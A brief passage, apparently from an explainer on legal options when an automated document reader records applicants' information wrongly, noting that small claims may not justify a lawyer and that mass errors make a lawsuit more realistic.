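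Even a strong claim for $8,000 may not be worth a lawyer's fee. A lawsuit is more realistic if the same document reader got information wrong about thousands of applicants, and their lawyers would ask for the action log first.
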